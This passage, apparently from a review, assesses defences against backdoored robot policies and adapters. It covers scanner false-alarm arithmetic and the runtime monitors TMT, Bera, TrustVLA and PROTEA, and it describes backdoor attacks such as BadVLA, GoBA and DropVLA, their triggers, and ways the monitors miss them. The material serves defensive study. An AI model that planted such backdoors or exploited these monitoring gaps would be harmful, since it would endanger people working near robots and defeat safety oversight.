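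The evidence that the behavioural detector transfers is promising but limited. It raised no false alarms on four clean adapters, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%, and each new base model had only one clean adapter. In the administrator-trigger experiment, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, which would have been a false alarm at the original cut-off. The task also makes detection unusually easy because there is only one wrong way to label an injection. A defender testing a chatbot or a robot may not know which change in behaviour to look for.

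### Why most alerts could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alerts when malicious adapters are rare. Suppose that a hub has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are malicious. A scanner with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% gives:

- True alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- Share of alerts that are right: 95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

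The hub's staff would have to investigate about 22 adapters for each malicious one they found. They might start ignoring the alerts, or delete nearly 2,000 harmless adapters to remove 95 malicious ones. These figures are invented, since the real number of malicious adapters is unknown.

For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that a scanner achieves this rate would require testing it on roughly 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, 20 times as many as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested. Those adapters would also need to be as varied as the ones people upload, with different ranks, tasks and training settings.

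A second test could remove most of the false alerts. If staff ran a behavioural test on the 2,093 flagged adapters, with the same error rates as the first scanner and independent errors, about 90 true alerts and 40 false ones would remain. About 69% of the alerts would then be correct. The errors might not be independent, since an unusual but harmless adapter could trigger both tests.

For a single integrator, an alert raises the chance that a downloaded adapter is malicious from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the integrator can easily choose another adapter if one exists. If there is no alert, the chance falls to about 0.005%. But that figure assumes a 95% detection rate, and the actual rate might be close to zero for a kind of backdoor that the scanner wasn't designed or trained to detect.

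### What changes for robot policies

None of these three studies tested a robot policy, and no published test of an adapter scanner on one appears to exist. Sun and colleagues came closest by testing PEFTGuard on adapters for two models that process images. It was 99.7% accurate on adapters for an image classifier, where the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. It was 99.3% accurate on adapters for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, but there the trigger was a phrase in the text. The first result shows that backdoors with visual triggers can leave detectable patterns in an adapter's weights, at least when PEFTGuard has been trained on the same attack.

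Scanners for language models should be easiest to adapt to robots whose planner is a language model. For example, the poisoned adapters in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robot car modified models similar to those in the scanner studies. However, weight scanners for LoRA can't examine a soft prompt because it has no correction matrices.

Probing a VLA model is harder because its trigger could be an object, a camera viewpoint or the position of the arm. A list of suspicious words covers none of these. Lelle's detector needs about 1,260 short answers (21 texts × 60 prompts), which a graphics card can produce quickly. Testing a robot properly means running a rollout, a complete attempt at a task, for each probe. Suppose an integrator wants to try 20 objects, 5 camera angles and 5 starting positions of the arm, with 10 rollouts of each combination because robots sometimes fail anyway:

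20 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 rollouts

At one minute each, this takes about three and a half days of continuous running. The tests would still miss a trigger that is not among the 20 objects, or one that also requires a code word. Simulation costs less and doesn't put anyone at risk, but a simulated sticker may not look enough like the real one to set off the backdoor.

An integrator could save time by checking individual predictions instead of complete rollouts. They would paste objects into recorded camera images and compare the movements the policy predicts with and without each object. At OpenVLA's speed of about six predictions a second, 5,000 predictions would take about 14 minutes. This test could miss a backdoor that responds only to a certain arm position late in the task, or one that pushes the arm slightly off course at every step. It would also produce false alarms, because a clean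 policy should also change the arm's path when a new object is in the way, such as a bottle between the cup and the tray.

The integrator needs clean adapters for comparison to tell a suspicious change from a sensible one, and few exist. The singular-value method used 500 adapters of known status for each base model. If training a VLA adapter took 10 hours on one graphics card, training 500 would take 5,000 hours, and a new base model would require another set. Downloading adapters from a hub would be faster, but nobody has verified that they are clean. A scanner trained on backdoored adapters labeled "clean" might learn to accept those backdoors.

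Robot adapter files can also contain fully retrained layers, as the SO-101 adapter's file does. A scanner that reads only the low-rank corrections would skip those layers.

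## Tests of detection and repair while the robot runs

A backdoored adapter that passes screening behaves normally until its trigger appears, so the last chance to stop it comes while the robot is working. Unlike a screening test, a runtime monitor doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the trigger is already in the camera's view or in the instruction. But the monitor may have only a fraction of a second to react, and every task the robot attempts is another chance for a false alarm.

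Suppose again that an adapter makes a robot drop a cup whenever a certain sticker is on the table. The sticker appears in the camera image, but it looks no more dangerous than anything else on the table. The policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, may differ from those in an ordinary run. If the robot has a separate planner, one of the planned steps may be wrong. Finally, the gripper opens, and by then a monitor that checks only the robot's actions can do little to prevent the drop. Three monitors from 2026, TMT, Bera and TrustVLA, use the activations, and a fourth, PROTEA, checks the planned steps.

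### Learning what an ordinary run looks like

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for VLA models that learns only from benign runs (those without a trigger, whether or not the robot succeeds). The defender runs the suspect policy on some known tasks and records its activations. This requires access to the model's internals, but not an example of the trigger or a clean copy of the policy.

The defender trains two networks on these recordings. The token network learns what the policy's input tokens, the vectors for image patches and words, usually look like. In training, the software mixes the tokens X with random noise ε:

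Z = (1 − t)X + tε

The token network f learns to predict ε − X from the mixture. When t is 0, the mixture contains no noise, and the best prediction is −X because the noise averages to zero. X + f(X) should therefore be close to zero for familiar tokens, and its average squared size is the anomaly score. The network also receives the average of the tokens from the robot's previous observation, which carries some information about how far the task has progressed.

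The layer network predicts how each layer of the backbone will change the tokens. If a trigger leaves the tokens looking ordinary but alters how the policy processes them, the prediction errors grow. The defender uses further benign runs to set a threshold for each network's score, and either score can raise an alarm.

In use, the layer network monitors a single pair of neighbouring layers. The detector can choose that pair only after the token network flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and the prediction errors are also unusual. It then picks the pair with the largest excess error. All the reported results on unfamiliar tasks come after this step. If a robot first encountered a trigger during an unfamiliar task, it would have to rely on the token network alone.

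### How well TMT works on unfamiliar tasks

The developers tested TMT on OpenVLA-OFT with three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail when a white patch is in view. GoBA makes it pick up a particular box instead of the object the user asked for. DropVLA opens the gripper when an ordinary word in the instruction coincides with a red dot in the image.

The detector was trained on benign runs from three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on other tasks in the suite. In the table, the detection rate is the share of triggered runs with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign runs with at least one alarm. Delay is measured in queries, where a query is one call to the policy for a new chunk of movement.

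| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average delay after the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 queries |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 queries |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 queries |

The token network alone would have detected only 0.6% of the GoBA runs and 15.2% of the DropVLA runs, so nearly all protection against these two attacks depends on the earlier incident.

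The average delay of 5.68 queries for DropVLA is long for an attack that opens the gripper. If each query produced eight actions and the robot carried out ten actions a second, the delay would last about 4.5 seconds, and the robot could already have dropped whatever it was holding. The average also leaves out the quarter of triggered runs that TMT missed. For GoBA, false alarms are the larger problem. A robot that attempted 200 unfamiliar tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about 17 times.

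Both problems shrink when the defender can record benign runs of every task. With those recordings, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA runs with 0.6% false alarms, and all DropVLA runs with 1.25% false alarms and a delay of 2.4 queries. An integrator whose robot repeats the same few tasks can therefore expect better protection than one who lets users request any task.

TMT also worked against GoBA on two other policies. It detected 87.7% of triggered runs on π0.5 with no false alarms, and 83.3% on VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The developers call their comparisons with other detectors "post-hoc" but don't say what they had seen beforehand. A new test with every setting fixed in advance would therefore be stronger evidence.

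In the physical test, TMT detected 100% of attacks with no false alarms. The test used π0.5 on a WidowX arm, with GoBA as the only attack. The developers trained TMT on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with "30 rollouts per evaluation task". They don't state how many of these contained the trigger. Rival detectors in the same test had false-alarm rates that include 8.33% and 26.67%, which fit 5 and 16 out of 60, so there were probably 60 benign runs and perhaps another 60 with the trigger. With no false alarms in 60 benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5%.

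The physical test was also easier than the simulated one. A much simpler anomaly detector that uses only the robot's state matched TMT's perfect score on the physical arm. In simulation, the same detector caught 0.6% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks and raised false alarms in 37.4% of benign runs.

### Erasing the trigger from the image

An alarm normally means stopping the robot. Bera instead tries to remove the trigger from the camera image so the robot can continue its task.

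The method is based on an observation about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of an image influences the others inside a network. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared attention in backdoored policies with and without a trigger in view. The two patterns were almost the same in the early layers of the image encoder, but in the late layers the trigger shifted attention away from the object the robot should grasp and towards itself. This would explain why a backdoored policy performs well on ordinary images, since the early processing is intact and there is no trigger to draw the late layers' attention away from the task.

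Bera uses this pattern in three steps:

1. It locates unusual patches. The defender first records the encoder's output for about a fifth of the successful clean runs, and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the patch vectors. For a new image, each patch vector b gets the score (b − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ), which measures its distance from the mean relative to normal variation. With a single number that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would score ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9.
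2. It masks the patches that have a high score and also draw unusually strong attention in the later layers. Requiring both protects objects that are merely rare or merely important to the task.
3. It reconstructs the masked area from its surroundings, using a decoder trained to fill in missing parts of images. The policy then receives the repaired image.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on physical robots with OpenVLA and with DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands. The attacks made the robot do something hazardous, such as hit a teddy bear or collide with the table. The results table gives averages over four tasks, including grasping a drink can and shaking hands, with 30 trials per task.

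| Policy | ASR before | ASR with Bera | Clean performance before | Clean performance with Bera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.3% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 93.3% | 8.3% | 87.5% | 85.8% |

Even when the hazardous movement was prevented, the robot didn't always complete the task. With the trigger present, DexGraspVLA did what the user wanted in 74.2% of trials with Bera running, compared with 34.2% with the best of six existing defences. Blanking out the suspect patches instead of reconstructing them gave much worse overall results.

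The main trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the camera's view, far more conspicuous than most everyday objects. A red bottle cap, which fit the scene, was harder to remove. That is a concern because a sensible attacker would choose an object normally found on the table.

Bera doesn't require retraining the policy, but the defender has to fine-tune the decoder on images from the robot's own tasks. The policy also has to process the image again after each repair. Li and colleagues call the decoder lightweight but report no running time, so it is unclear whether Bera can keep up with a fast policy.

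### A repair that checks its own work

Several of the same researchers later measured the delay in a related defence, *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It uses the policy's activations to estimate how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image. This uncertainty varies across the image in ordinary runs, but a trigger made it nearly uniform in the backdoored policies they studied.

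When TrustVLA detects this change, it uses attention to pick small candidate regions, up to 16 of the image's 256 patches, and covers them one at a time. It accepts a region as the trigger only if covering it brings the score back to normal. It then fills in that region, or stops the robot if no region passes.

In simulation, TrustVLA raised the success rate on triggered tasks under the BadVLA attack from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the LIBERO suite. Against INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive a user's fine-tuning, the range was 86.6% to 97.4%. It gave no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack. Two simple attempts to disrupt the trigger, compressing the image and adding noise to it, left both backdoors completely effective.

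On a physical arm running a π0.5 policy with a BadVLA backdoor, the trigger cut success to 1 in 30 trials on each of two tasks. TrustVLA restored it to 15 in 30 for putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 in 30 for stacking blocks. Without the trigger, the same policy succeeded in 17 of 30 strawberry trials and 28 of 30 block trials, so most of the remaining strawberry failures would probably have happened anyway. An unpoisoned policy succeeded in 26 strawberry trials and all 30 block trials. Planting the backdoor therefore seems to have made the robot worse at the strawberry task, and TrustVLA doesn't repair that damage.

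The policy took 103 to 114 milliseconds per query, and TrustVLA added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds on clean runs and 16 to 50 on triggered ones. Some queries were delayed longer than these averages. On the Spatial suite with BadVLA, the trigger raised the average added time from 17.6 to 49.2 milliseconds, but TrustVLA searched for a region in 7.5% of queries. If those searches account for the whole increase, each took about 31.6/0.075 = 421 milliseconds, roughly four times as long as the policy.

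TrustVLA did badly against attacks it wasn't designed for. When TMT's developers tested it on unfamiliar tasks, it detected every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs and 0.4% of DropVLA runs. It also raised false alarms in 50.9% of the benign GoBA runs and missed every triggered run in their physical test. The developers had an interest in showing that a rival was weak, and they had to adapt its software themselves, but the gap is too large to dismiss. BadVLA scrambles the policy's perception of the scene, whereas under GoBA the robot competently performs the wrong task, so a monitor that detects scrambled perception may miss GoBA.

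Erasing things from a robot's view is also risky. If Bera or TrustVLA mistook a glass or someone's hand for a trigger, the robot would move as if the space were empty. Even a correct repair can cause a collision when the trigger is a real mug between the arm and its target. Stopping is safer for a table-mounted arm that works near people, though perhaps not for a robot carrying something hot or balancing on two legs.

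Newer backdoors may be harder to catch. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that one common anomaly detector's success rate fell from 96–98% to 1–18% against them, although some other detectors still flagged the attacks.

### Retraining after an alarm

Editing the image leaves the backdoor in the policy's weights. *TMT* also describes a way to train it out without a clean copy of the policy. The defender freezes one copy of the backdoored policy as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. The same movements are played out in two versions of a scene, one with the trigger and one without. In both versions, the student learns to copy what the teacher does when the trigger is absent:

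‖π_s(o) − π(o)‖² + ‖π_s(õ) − π(o)‖²

Here π is the teacher, π_s is the student, o is the ordinary observation and õ is the same observation with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to ignore the trigger.

In preliminary tests on LIBERO-10, success on triggered tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks. Clean performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Ordinary clean fine-tuning removed far less of the backdoor in several of the earlier experiments.

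The defender has to know the trigger to build the second version of the scene. An alarm narrows the search, since the trigger must have been in the image, the instruction or the robot's state at that moment, but someone still has to identify the object or word responsible. There is no reason to expect this training to remove a second trigger that nobody has found.

### Judging each step of a plan

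*PROTEA* protects robots whose planner writes out its steps. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) designed it to catch harm that builds up over several steps. The researchers gave Popular Science the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier.

PROTEA first removes from its description of the scene any objects that the plan doesn't involve. A language model then classifies each step in turn as safe or malicious, given the permitted actions, the current state of the scene and the steps already taken. If it classifies the step as safe, a second call to a language model updates the scene, for example by recording that the medicine is now in the box. If it classifies the step as malicious, the robot stops.

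To test this, the researchers took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the model reads the whole plan and full scene at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

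| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Precision, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, judging step by step did not catch more harmful plans and produced more false alarms. The models flagged steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, or that were only wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. But PROTEA substantially raised the recall of three weaker judges, including on the hardest plans. With the whole-plan check, Phi-4 had caught 50.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Llama 3.3 78.7%.

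If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok's 68.9% would mean that PROTEA flagged about 43% of the harmless ones (0.946 × 0.311/0.689), compared with 7% for the whole-plan check. At that rate, almost all of the alarms in a real kitchen would be false, because nearly every plan there is harmless, and a household would probably soon switch the checker off.

Altaweel and colleagues don't report how long their checker takes. A 20-step plan needs up to 40 model calls, although the robot could carry out one step while the checker judges the next. The checker that Xie and Wei-Kocsis added to their robot car took 8–9 seconds on a single command.

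PROTEA checks only the written plan. If the plan correctly specifies grasping a cup but a backdoored policy grasps a knife instead, PROTEA would miss the switch because every written step is still safe. A VLA model may have no written plan to check. PROTEA also depends on an accurate description of the scene, so a compromised perception module could make its check fail by reporting the wrong object.

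The judge may even miss a wrong plan, because its listed inputs don't include the user's request. A plan that neatly puts the cup in the wrong cupboard could pass. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of running a backdoored planner. They demonstrated a harmful plan on a physical robot but didn't measure how often PROTEA would stop one.

### Limits that the policy can't change

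An integrator can also limit the robot's speed, force and workspace in the controller that drives the motors. These limits apply whatever the trigger is, because they don't depend on the camera or the instruction. They have to run in software that the policy's supplier can't alter, or an attacker could remove them.

Speed limits make collisions less harmful because the energy of a moving arm, ½mv², rises with the square of its speed. An arm with 4 kilograms of moving mass has 2 joules of energy at 1 metre per second, but 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. A force limit restricts how hard the arm can press, and a workspace limit can keep it away from where a person stands. Together, these limits would make an attack like BadVLA, which sends the arm off course, much less dangerous.

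Limits on speed, reach and force do little to stop an ordinary movement used for the wrong purpose. In a physical demonstration of GoBA, TMT's developers told the arm to put a carrot in a pot, but an eggplant on the table made it pick up a knife and move it to the middle of the workspace. The movement needed no unusual speed or reach. The attack that made an industrial arm drop screws also stayed within the limits, because it opened the gripper early. A force limit low enough to protect a hand from a knife might stop the robot from cutting an apple.

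Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that traditional robot safety methods don't address the new weaknesses that language models bring. Their system, RoboGuard, applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and rejects plans that break those rules. For example, a rule against moving a knife near a person could stop a plan that a speed limit would allow.

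Speed limits also give a monitor more time. With DropVLA's 4.5-second delay, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel about 1.1 metres before the alarm, compared with 23 centimetres at 0.05 metres per second. However, the slower robot would take five times as long to do everything else.

### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | Access needed | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
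| TMT | Activations, and benign runs of the same policy | 0 to 5.7 queries on average for unfamiliar tasks on OpenVLA-OFT | Three attacks in simulation, one on a physical arm |
| Bera | Encoder activations and attention, clean runs, and a trained decoder | Not reported | Physical robots, two policies, 30 trials per task |
| TrustVLA | Activations and attention throughout the model, and clean runs | 6–21 ms per query on clean runs, 16–50 ms on triggered runs | Two attacks in simulation, one on a physical arm; weak in another team's tests on other attacks |
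| PROTEA | Written plan, scene description and a trusted language model | Up to two model calls per step; time not reported | Household plans with inserted harm, one physical demonstration |
| Speed, force and workspace limits | The robot's motor controller | Not measured in these studies | No direct test against backdoors in these studies |

The three activation monitors work only for people who run the policy on their own computers, because companies that sell access to a policy over the internet don't usually reveal its activations. PROTEA and the physical limits don't have this restriction.

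For people who combine adapters, the need for clean runs may matter more than the milliseconds of delay. Merging in another adapter or changing a scaling factor alters the activations, so the defender would probably have to record new clean runs and reset the thresholds each time. In a small calibration test by Fu and colleagues, TrustVLA's false-alarm rate was 17.2% with 5 clean samples, 4.5% with 20 and 2.5% with 40. A lab that tries a dozen combinations would need 480 clean samples to reach the 2.5% rate for all of them.

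The defender also has to be sure that the trigger doesn't appear in the clean runs used for calibration. If the trigger is an ordinary blue mug and one is on the table during those runs, a monitor could learn to treat the backdoor's activations as normal. Recording the runs on a nearly empty table would reduce that risk but also make the monitor more likely to raise false alarms in a cluttered kitchen.
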